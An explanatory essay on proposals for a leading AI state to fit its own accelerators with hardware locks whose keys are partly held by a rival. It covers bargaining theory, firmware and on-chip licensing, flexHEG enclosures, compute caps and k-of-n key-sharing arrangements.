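# Hardware locks and foreign-held cryptographic keys on a leading state's own AI chips

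## Why a leading state might lock its own AI chips

A hardware lock on an AI chip is a mechanism, in the chip or its casing, that stops the chip or limits what it can do unless set conditions are met. A state could use such locks to control the chips it sells to others, but the state that is ahead in AI (the leader) could also build them into its own chips. It would let other countries hold some of the cryptographic keys that keep the chips running or change their limits. Those countries would include the state that most fears the leader's progress (the rival). This would be meant to reassure the rival, which would have less reason to attack before the leader pulls further ahead if it had some control over the leader's computing power.

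In most writing on the subject, the leader is the United States and the rival is China. Patell and Guest (2026) use the same framing in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They warn that AI might one day give the United States such a large advantage that it could threaten the survival of other states at little risk to itself, and that a government that saw this coming might take extreme action to prevent it. Nobody knows whether AI can confer an advantage that large, but the fear of it could be enough to provoke such action.

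### Computing power as a handle on AI

An accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic that AI needs, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that fill AI data centres. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step against a body of data until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, which applies its weights to an input to produce an answer. Training a leading model takes a huge number of accelerators working together. Inference requires more accelerators as more copies of the model run, and some of those copies may be doing AI research.

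Ideas, software and data also matter, but they are easy to copy and hard to see. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles. AI chips, however, can be counted. Each performs only so many operations per second, so knowing how many chips a state has gives an upper limit on the computation it can do in a month. Miles Brundage makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), and adds that the small number of suppliers makes it feasible to know where the most advanced chips are.

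Caps on chips or training runs only loosely limit what the resulting models can do, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation.

### Why a promise is not enough

If a leading state promised not to exploit its advantage, the promise could fail because of what political scientists call the commitment problem. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by James Fearon, gives the standard account. War destroys things, so there should always be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that states sometimes miss it because they bluff about their strength and resolve. They can also miss it when they know everything about each other, because no authority stands above them to enforce their agreements. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to the terms it offers today, and both sides know it will be able to demand better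 ones later.

A small example, similar to Fearon's model, shows the mechanism. In each of ten periods, two states, a leader and a rival, divide something worth 100, such as land, trade terms or influence over third countries. The leader makes a demand, and the rival accepts it or fights. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. The rival has a 50% chance of winning a war in the first period and a 20% chance from the second period on, when the leader's AI has matured.

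| The rival's choice | Period 1 | Periods 2 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 50 | 450 | 500, less the cost of war |
| Keep the peace | at most 100 | 180, less the cost of war | at most 280, less the cost of war |

If the rival fights at once, it gets half of 1,000, or 500, less the cost of the war. If it keeps the peace, the leader can give it at most the whole 100 in the first period. After that, the leader will offer only what the rival could get by fighting then, which is 20% of 900, or 180, less the same cost. War at once is therefore better for the rival by 220 (500 minus 280). Both states would gain from a deal that split the value of the later periods more evenly, but the leader cannot credibly promise to keep to one.

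The cost of war does not affect the rival's decision unless it exceeds 180. Above that, the rival's later threat to fight is not credible, so it can expect nothing after the first period. It then compares 500 minus the cost of war with 100, and fights early if the war costs it less than 400.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats the rising state's promises as somewhat more credible. It can credibly promise at most everything except what it could secure by fighting later. In the example, the leader could later secure 720 minus its own cost of war, which leaves the rival with 180 plus that cost. The rival therefore fights early only if the war would cost the two states less than 220 combined. Powell's general condition has the same form. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting.

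So the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the rival's chance still falls from 50% to 20%, but in nine equal steps. At the start, it can get up to 100 from one period of peace and still have an option to fight worth 420, for a total of up to 520. Fighting at once is worth 500 (the 420 and the 500 are both before war costs). Waiting is better at the start and in every later period.

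In Fearon's account, the rival attacks mainly because it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger leader, rather than a later invasion. The argument holds even if the leader is not aggressive and the rival does not misjudge it, because in the model each understands the other's aims perfectly. Reassuring the rival therefore takes more than statements of good intent.

Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to commit itself to a milder policy in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary felt most exposed, but nothing would have held it to that commitment once it was stronger, so offering it would have achieved little. Fearon claims only that this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

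The case for locks rests on the same article's argument that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since doing so may avoid an attack. Fearon explains the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others make matching gains, in this way. In the worked example, suppose that limits on the leader's chips kept the rival's later chance of winning at 45% instead of 20%. Peace would then be worth up to 505 less the cost of war, which would remove the reason to fight early. The leader could still grow stronger, but the limits would have to hold in the second period and after, when the leader has most to gain from removing them.

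### Whether AI would shift power that far

In a chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon himself argues that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. To attack a nuclear-armed state safely, the leading state would have to destroy or block practically all of its weapons in a single operation that nobody can rehearse. The defender could respond with decoys, command systems cut off from outside networks, or small warheads smuggled into the attacker's cities in advance. If he is right, a rival with a secure nuclear force has less to fear from the later periods, and an early war would do it far more harm than the example assumes.

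I find no reason in this to dismiss the problem, though it does shrink it.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, distinguishes what the technology can do from what leaders believe it can do. A mistaken belief that a disarming strike is near could still motivate an attack. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that unfounded worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Early action can also fall well short of open war. Sabotage and cyberattacks on data centres require much less of a state than an invasion does, and the less an action requires, the smaller the shift in power that makes it tempting.

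A rival's uncertainty also makes the leader's task easier. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy others. The leader then only has to lower the rival's estimate of the danger below the point at which the rival would act, rather than eliminate all suspicion.

Patell and Guest also name two problems that weaken ordinary pledges. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The people in charge, or their aims, may also change once such power is within reach. Both problems affect public promises and, to varying degrees, costly signals and assets placed in escrow. A measure that removes the dangerous option would work better, if it could be built.

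### Chips that need signatures from abroad

Every accelerator runs firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions. Whoever can replace the firmware can change what the chip does, so manufacturers protect it with digital signatures.

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a file. The public key can be shared with anyone, and it lets a person or machine check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the file since. Deriving the private key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computation. A chip with the right public key in its permanent memory can therefore check each new firmware file without a network connection and refuse any file that lacks a valid signature.

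Today the key used to sign a chip's firmware updates normally belongs to the manufacturer. Under the proposal, the rival state also generates a key pair, keeps the private key at home and hands over only the public key, which goes into the leading state's chips. If the chips require both the manufacturer's and the rival's signatures, neither state can change the firmware alone. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general version, the k-of-n rule, under which at least k of n authorised parties must sign an update.

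The same check can govern an operating licence, a signed permission with an expiry date, without which the chip stops or slows down. A rival that objected to the leader's conduct could decline to sign the next licence, and the chips would stop when the old one ran out. The rival would not need to send a command or break into anything.

All of this depends on the circuit that checks signatures, because someone who can bypass that circuit, or replace the public key stored beside it, doesn't need anyone's signature.

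### Where the idea stands

No state has offered to lock its own chips in this way. The main designs are research proposals, and the closest to a full scheme is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), an idea from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. In the original version, a chip would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, without reporting to any authority, and those rules would limit what later rules could contain.

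Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the concept in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a series of reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. Their design puts the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data going in or out must pass through this second chip. An attempt to open the enclosure wipes the secret keys inside and can also destroy the accelerator. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set the rules.

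Petrie and colleagues also scale back parts of the original vision. They doubt that a chip can check every rule by itself, because some things, such as malicious intent, are not technical properties of a computation. They expect early versions to need physical inspections and a register of chip owners. They use the term flexHEG even for a device that only proves what it has done and enforces nothing.

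The companion report on international uses, Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), comes closest to proposing that a leading state lock its own chips. It lists ways to keep one state from getting too far ahead, including a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power through operating licences. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often. Its value is the bargaining power it gives states that are behind, which could press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

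Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that, instead of limiting computation, leading states would rather make a narrower commitment, such as a guarantee not to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. A leading state could then keep most of the benefits of its progress. But checking such a guarantee might eventually require monitoring a country's entire research effort, whereas a limit on computation is comparatively easy to define and check.

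Hardware off-switches and on-chip metering of computation are still at the research and development stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Proposals for international AI agreements nonetheless often include mechanisms of this kind. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), four include kill-switches and three include licences that a chip can check offline.

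Actual legislation targets chips in foreign hands, not the leading state's own. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require security mechanisms on advanced chips that are exported or transferred abroad, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also treats location checks as a tool against smuggling. The American semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, privately told a congressman that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Reporting a chip's location to the government of the country that designed it is much easier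 than restraining that government.

### From drawing to working chip

An accelerator is made in several stages, often by different companies in different countries. Engineers first design the circuits, including any lock. A specialist workshop turns the design into masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. In fabrication, a factory uses light to print those patterns onto silicon wafers, one layer at a time. Other factories make the memory chips, which hold data close to the processor. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into a single unit, which is tested and loaded with firmware and keys. Only a few firms can do some of these steps, but the leading state may have authority over several of them, and designing a chip without the lock requires no new science.

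Under an agreement that requires several states' signatures to change the rules on existing chips, no participant could suddenly rewrite them alone. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state able to make its own chips could still leave gradually by resuming production of chips without the mechanism, but the others would at least have time to react.

A rival weighing the offer would therefore have to judge whether the leader could open the locks, since the leader's companies designed the chips, wrote the firmware and keep the machines in their own buildings. It would also have to judge whether the leader could bypass the locks by using new chips made without them or computing power that was never locked.

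## Chips that stop without a fresh licence

A rival that could send the leader's chips a command to stop would gain very little. The leader runs the data centres, so it could block the command by unplugging a cable, filtering the traffic or moving the machines into a shielded room. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring permission is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip.

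If a leader's chips need fresh operating licences from a rival, cutting the connection would also cut off the licences, and the chips would stop when their current ones expired. The rival would not need to know where the chips are. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide such a scheme into the licence itself, a meter that tracks how much of it the chip has used, and a throttle that restricts the chip when the licence runs out. The throttle need not stop the chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have described a scheme in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically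 Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that slows AI work gradually. A milder option than a complete shutdown might make the rival more willing to use its power and the leader more willing to grant it.

### An off-switch repeated thousands of times

The most detailed design is the one that Petrie set out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). It scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the accelerator. Each block does one simple job that the chip cannot do without, such as part of an addition or the routing of data to the left or right, and does it only while it has an allowance. A block gets its allowance as follows:

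1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, from electrical noise in a small loop of logic gates.
2. The chip sends the nonce out, and the owner passes it to the authoriser, which could be a regulator, a foreign state or several states together.
3. The authoriser signs the nonce with its private key and returns the result. This is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit, where no later update can change it.
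5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Every operation that the block lets through reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its piece of logic, and the chip's results become useless.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing a valid licence, since the next request will contain a different number. If a million chips had ten thousand blocks each, and each block needed two licences a day, they would use 36 trillion licences in five years. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any of that many earlier ones at about 10^-25. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so after a power cut a data centre would need fresh licences before it could compute anything.

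Checking the signature takes up most of the circuitry. Petrie estimates that the check needs about 9,000 logic gates, which puts a whole block at roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre accelerator. Samar Ansari argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that 40,000 looks barely enough once designers add the protections against tampering that smartcards and payment terminals carry. Even if those protections tripled the size of each block, the total would be only 1.5% of the chip. Fitting thousands of blocks into an already crowded layout is probably a bigger problem than the number of transistors. A faulty block could also stop a chip that has a valid licence.

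Licensing also means sending data out of the leader's most sensitive buildings. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send one 16-byte number from each, or 160 kilobytes in total. Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with fewer blocks. The numbers look random to an observer, so a spy could hide stolen data among them. Petrie acknowledges this concern, especially for data centres with no outside connection.

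Having so many copies means an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. Petrie mainly considers attacks by a secret billion-dollar project outside any government. A state whose own companies design the chip would be much harder to defend against.

Petrie would also mix several types of block in each chip, in case someone breaks one kind of cryptography. One type uses no cryptography. The authoriser and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each request lists 50 of them that a valid licence must contain. With monthly licences, about 100 requests over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits. A forger would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request, or some 33 million combinations. If the block enforces a one-second wait between attempts, trying them all takes about a year.

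Someone also has to decide how much use each licence allows. Petrie suggests enough for several days, so that a broken network link does not halt a data centre. But this also means that if the rival refuses to sign a new licence, the leader can keep using its chips until the last one runs out.

### Firmware, silicon or a sealed box

Security blocks have to be designed into a chip, but a firmware lock could be added to existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles (the ticks that time the chip's operations). Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in about six days. The chip accepts the file only if the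 signature is valid, the identity number is its own and the licence number is higher than any it has used before.

This requires a chip that loads only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, blocks a return to older versions and has memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 meets these conditions, but the memory may be scarce. It consists of fuses that the chip can blow only once, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds remain unused. If a chip had 100 spare fuses, blew one per licence and lasted five years, it could accept a new licence only every 18 days on average, so the rival's refusal might take more than two weeks to have an effect. Petrie also suggests an alternative in which the chip sends out a random number each time it starts, much as the security blocks do.

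In this design, the authoriser's public key is part of the firmware. The leading state's chip company could therefore use a firmware update to replace the key, unless updates also need a foreign signature.

Companies have sold chips with comparable restrictions for commercial reasons. Intel sells licences that unlock functions on its processors, and in 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Petrie estimated in 2024 that firmware licensing could be ready within a year and a sturdier hardware version in two to four years. Both could use the same licence files, so the states could start with firmware and keep the same procedure when chips with the hardware version arrived.

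FlexHEG, the sealed enclosure with its own guarantee processor, can enforce much more than an on/off licence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a processor on the accelerator's only data path can monitor how chips work together and encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. The processor can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the accelerator's designers would not have to disclose its internal workings.

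Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic over an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting the traffic to its memory about 11%. These estimates cover only the encryption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists as an open question how much performance would be lost by passing everything through the guarantee processor.

The enclosure has to keep out drills and probes while letting out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Fine wires in its walls change electrical properties when someone cuts them, and a battery keeps these sensors working when the power is off. After a breach, charged capacitors could destroy the accelerator with a surge of voltage. A larger box around a whole rack of servers would be easier to build, but technicians could not open it to replace a broken chip.

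Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG's guarantee processor could also block the accelerator unless the owner regularly installs a firmware update, for example every three months. Withholding the update would then have the same effect as withholding a licence.

A modified network card could serve as the guarantee processor for chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it. Building it into new accelerators takes longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

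Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed it among the mechanisms without a working prototype. Ansari's scale in that paper has four levels: "currently deployable", "near-term" (needing engineering work but no fundamental research), "requires R&D" (plausible, but with no working prototype) and "speculative".

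| Place for the lock | What it can enforce | How soon | Rating in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing firmware | Stops a chip after a set number of clock cycles | Within a year, by Petrie's 2024 estimate | No rating of its own. The closest entry is near-term on existing commercial security features, but requires R&D to withstand a hostile state |
| Blocks spread through the chip | Stops a chip after a set number of operations | Two to four years for hardware licensing in general, by the same estimate, then years to replace older chips | Requires R&D |
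| FlexHEG enclosure | Stops a chip, or limits training runs, cluster size and where models can run | Under two years to design and test a retrofit (Scher and Thiergart); 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in versions to displace older chips (Petrie and Aarne) | Requires R&D |

A rival might particularly want an arrangement in which several parties must sign before a large training run can begin. This arrangement has the lowest rating, "speculative", and nobody has built a prototype.

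### What a cap can limit

A licence that only switches chips on and off applies to all work equally. Usage caps are more selective, and each kind of cap requires the hardware to measure something different.

The simplest cap limits the total number of operations. O'Gara and colleagues list several things a meter could count, including arithmetic operations, memory traffic, data sent between chips and energy. Clock cycles are relatively easy to count and hard to falsify, but counting them doesn't distinguish training from other work, such as weather forecasting. Arithmetic operations are a closer measure of AI work. The H100 already has counters for them, but engineers designed these for debugging, not for use against a dishonest owner.

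A cap on cluster size limits how many chips can work together. One version, which O'Gara and colleagues call a fixed set, gives a group of chips fast connections to each other but only a low-bandwidth link to the outside. A looser version gives each chip a cryptographic identity and a maximum number of partners, which only an authorised signature can change. Chips in large clusters often fail, and it is still unclear how to replace them securely in a fixed set. Cluster caps are also easier to defeat than caps on individual chips, because a few compromised devices could carry training results between clusters that are meant to be separate.

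Bandwidth caps exploit a difference between training and inference. Chips that train a model together must exchange gradients, the corrections to its weights, whereas chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Rough arithmetic shows why this could work. At two bytes each, a full set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights fills 2 terabytes. A link of 100 kilobytes a second would take more than seven months to carry that set, but could carry over ten thousand words of text a second.

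However, training is beginning to need less communication. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training about a hundredfold with comparable results. They conclude that the long-run value of bandwidth caps is increasingly doubtful.

A hundredfold saving cuts the 2 terabytes to the equivalent of 20 gigabytes, but how much this matters depends on how low the cap is. At 1 gigabyte a second, a limit that the US export-control agency has raised for comment, sending 20 gigabytes takes 20 seconds. At 100 kilobytes a second it takes more than two days, so a cap that leaves room only for text would still obstruct training. It would also obstruct legitimate work, because loading a new 2-terabyte model onto the chips would take the same seven months unless inspectors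 supervised an exception. Ansari rates bandwidth limits inside the chip as speculative and external ones, such as slower cables, as near-term.

The most selective cap lets chips run only approved workloads, such as a particular model that an authority has signed together with its safeguards. Petrie mentions this as future work for the off-switch. Petrie and colleagues would use it in flexHEG as a fallback, so that a chip whose licence has lapsed could still run workloads from an approved list. If the rival refused a fresh licence, new training would stop, but hospitals and businesses could keep running the models they depend on. But it would be hard to force owners to update the fallback rules, so a loophole could persist for years. People may also discover what a model can do only after they have approved it.

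### Counting a training run across chips

Suppose the two states agree that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations, a threshold the US government once used for reporting requirements. Each accelerator can perform 10^15 operations a second, and training uses 40% of that.

| Chips in the run | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 | Operations per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 × 10^19 | 29 days | 10^21 |
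| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10^20 | 2.9 days | 10^20 |

A separate cap on each chip cannot enforce this limit. If every chip may perform 10^21 operations in 29 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips stays within the agreement, but a million chips can put 10^27 operations into one model. If the states lower the cap to 10^20 to prevent that, every chip has to stand idle for about 26 of the 29 days, whatever its owner uses it for. Long licences are also dangerous, because three days is enough for a million chips to complete a run that reaches the limit.

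The count therefore has to follow the model from chip to chip. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each guarantee processor keeps a log with one line for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds. The owner first switches the accelerator off and on to clear its memory, and its count begins at zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches the whole log. The receiving processor adds any lines it lacks, and if both logs have a line for the same chip, it keeps the higher number. The sum of all the lines is the amount of computation that could have gone into the data, and the processor halts the work when that sum reaches the cap.

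Logging each chip's operations on a separate line prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate lines, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000.

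For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full record of what all the chips did would grow by 10 gigabytes a second, faster than a solid-state drive can store it.

An owner could still try to cheat by saving a half-trained model and later passing it off as training data to start a new count. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data and certify that it is what the owner claims, or that the guarantee processor could accept large amounts of data only if someone had registered a digital fingerprint of them months earlier. With a cap of 10^26 and a delay of three months, an owner who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs in sequence, which Petrie and Aarne put at 30 months or more. A million-chip cluster would lose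 most of its advantage because it would have to wait three months after every three days of computing.

Developers could still evade the cap in some ways. Computation whose results are never transmitted, such as failed attempts at generating training examples, may escape the count. A developer could also train several specialised models separately, each under the cap, and combine them into a larger system, though Petrie and colleagues expect this to perform worse than a single large model. Owners could also take finished weights off the locked chips and refine or merge them elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues think this is somewhat unlikely to help more than a further tenfold increase in computation would, and they suggest setting the cap lower to allow for it.

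### What a training cap leaves free

A cap on training does not restrict how an owner uses a model that has already been trained. The 100,000 chips in the example could all switch to running the model. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight to produce each token, or fragment of a word. If the model has a trillion weights and the chips run at 10% of their peak, they could produce 5 million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies of the model each writing 50 tokens a second. The cap would not stop any of those copies from doing AI research.

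More inference can also make the same model more capable, for example by letting it reason for longer or by choosing the best of many answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that most proposals concentrate on training and leave this gap. A flexHEG device could in principle record inference too, but the states would have to agree on a separate limit for it, and much of the ordinary commercial use of AI is inference.

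Research into better algorithms also escapes the cap, because researchers can test many ideas in small runs, each far below 10^26 operations. Refining a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

A fixed cap becomes looser every year as improved methods let models reach a given level of performance with less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could lower the cap regularly. Between a leader and a rival, though, a lower cap might require both signatures, and the leader would have little reason to sign just after its researchers had found a way to do more within the old limit. The rival could respond by withholding operating licences, but that would stop training, inference, small experiments and all other work on the same chips that was not on the approved list.

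## Who holds the keys, and what each arrangement allows

The public keys a chip contains and the number of matching signatures it requires determine which states can stop a locked chip and which can unlock it. Some arrangements that look like joint control would leave the leading state free to act as it liked, while under others a fire in one building could shut down most of a country's AI.

### Licences, rules and refusals

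A key holder can use its private key to renew the operating licences that keep chips working, and to approve changes to the firmware, the usage caps and sometimes the list of keys itself. It can also stop the chips by refusing to sign a renewal, if the other holders cannot renew without it.

A rival could have one of these powers without the others. If rule changes need its signature but licences do not, it can prevent the leader from raising a cap but cannot halt the chips. If only licences need its signature, it can halt the chips until the leader installs firmware that no longer requires a licence. Control over rule changes therefore matters most, except in designs such as Petrie's off-switch, where the public key is built into the silicon and updates cannot change it.

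Licences also require far more signatures than rule changes. With a million chips, ten thousand security blocks on each and two licences a day per block, a key holder would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second, unless the designers let one signature cover many requests. A firmware lock that needs one licence per chip every six days would take about two signatures a second. A rule change needs only one signed file for all the chips, perhaps four times a year.

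A state can therefore keep its rule-change key in a vault with no network connection and have officials discuss each use. Its licence key has to be kept on a machine that signs automatically, day and night, which makes it much easier to steal. If the state uses separate keys for the two jobs, a thief who breaks into the licensing machine could keep chips running but could not rewrite their rules.

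### How many must sign

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n holders can approve a licence or a rule change. Blocking either takes n−k+1 refusals, which leaves fewer than k holders to sign. If five of nine must sign, any five can approve and any five can block, but raising the requirement to eight lets any two block.

The keys constrain the leader only if it controls fewer than the k needed to sign, and it can control keys it doesn't formally own. Suppose nine states, including the leader, hold one key each, and five must sign. If four of the other holders depend on the leader for their defence and it can pressure them all into signing, its own key gives it the fifth signature.

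The smallest interesting case has three key holders: the leader, the rival and a neutral custodian, which might be an international body or a third state. In the table, "freeing the chips" means continuing to license them or signing the removal of their limits.

| Rule | Who can free the chips | Who can stop them by refusing | What a pair could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | Any holder alone, including the leader | Only all three together | No pair is needed to free them, and no pair can stop them |
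| 2-of-3 | Any two holders | Any two holders | Leader and custodian can free them; rival and custodian can stop them or impose new rules |
| 3-of-3 | Only all three together | Any holder alone | No pair can free them |

The 1-of-3 rule would not restrain a leading state, which would sign its own licences. It is better suited to preventing shutoffs. Aarne and Petrie suggest licences that any one of several major states can sign, so that no government can switch off someone's chips unless all the others agree.

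Under 2-of-3, the custodian settles every dispute, because the rival needs its help to stop the chips and the leader needs its help to free them. This brings back the reliance on a trusted third party that flexHEG was meant to avoid. Petrie and colleagues propose the device as a substitute because they think it is extremely difficult to find or create a third party that all major powers would trust with such authority. The custodian also needs to resist bribes, threats and burglary by the most powerful state in the world.

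Several custodians would be harder to capture than one. With five custodians, there would be seven key holders in all. If four signatures were required, the leader would need three custodians on its side to free the chips, as would the rival to stop them. The balance is the same as in the 2-of-3 arrangement, but one custodian could not decide the outcome alone by changing its mind.

The 3-of-3 rule protects the rival best. A leader that stole the rival's key would still need the custodian's signature. But the custodian can also stop the leader's chips, by choice or by accident.

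Key holders can also have unequal powers. In *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (1991), Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, lists all five possible rules for sharing control among three holders and all twenty for four. One rule for three holders requires a particular holder and either of the other two. If that holder is the rival, the leader can never free the chips without the rival, but the two can still free them together if the custodian's key is lost.

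A chip that only counts signatures can enforce this rule if the rival holds two keys, the leader and the custodian hold one each, and three of the four must sign. The leader may dislike this arrangement because the rival and the custodian could together approve new rules over its objection. If the old rules expired, the leader would then have to install the new ones or lose the use of its chips.

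Simmons's own example was a treaty between the United States and three allies. The United States wanted a veto over some action, and the allies wanted a guarantee that it could not happen unless at least two of them agreed.

### What happens when the holders disagree

Aarne and Petrie examine the options for rules that several states update together. They assume an agreement that covers every participant's chips, so some of their provisions have different effects when only the leader's chips carry locks.

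In the basic arrangement, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a period written into it, such as three months. If the approvers cannot agree on a successor, a majority can extend the current version.

Requiring unanimity lets each approver block rules that serve someone else's politics. But the approver least worried about a risk can also block a new restriction, and agreement takes longer with more approvers. Smaller states could share one approver's key to give them some stake in the outcome.

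The main alternative is a supermajority vote, in which a change needs k of n votes and states may have different numbers of votes. A state then needs n−k+1 votes to block a change by itself. (Aarne and Petrie put it at n−k, but the remaining k votes would still pass the change.) If a state has fewer, the others could slow down the type of chip or model that it mainly uses, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, though a state might accept majority rule if it did not know whether it would be in the minority.

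Whether the rules expire determines which side a deadlock hurts. If they never expire, the leader can reject every proposal to tighten them and continue under the old cap. If they expire and only a unanimous vote can replace or extend them, a deadlock makes the leader's chips stop working, and the rival can cause one whenever it likes by voting no.

The threshold for extensions lies between these extremes, and it can undermine the rest of the arrangement. If one signature is enough, the leader can extend the current rules forever. If two of the three signatures are needed, the leader and the custodian can extend them together. The basic arrangement would thus guarantee a rival that nobody could loosen the rules without its consent, but it would not give the rival its own off-switch. Whether that would reassure the rival depends on how well a cap chosen today would restrain the leader in five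 years.

Extensions also make cheating possible. If the approvers agreed on stricter firmware after learning of a new danger, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old firmware and keep using it in a few data centres, where the chips would contain no evidence that a newer version existed. The leader could do this alone if an update needs unanimous consent but an extension needs only one signature. If an extension needs two signatures out of three, the leader would need an accomplice.

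Aarne and Petrie offer two remedies besides a higher threshold. The first is for chips to report which firmware they are running and block any return to an older version. But the leader could move some chips to a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit. The second is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not produce conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research, and the processor would be on the premises of the state it was supposed to restrain.

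A custodian's honesty is just as hard to check. A licence proves that someone issued it, but Petrie and colleagues note that it is much harder to prove that nobody has issued one.

### Fallbacks and promises about future rules

Much of the fear of a veto is that everything could stop at once. A fallback for lapsed chips would ease that fear. It would follow permanent rules, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. The rules could allow workloads from an approved list, as well as any computation on a cluster that is small enough and has a slow enough link to the outside.

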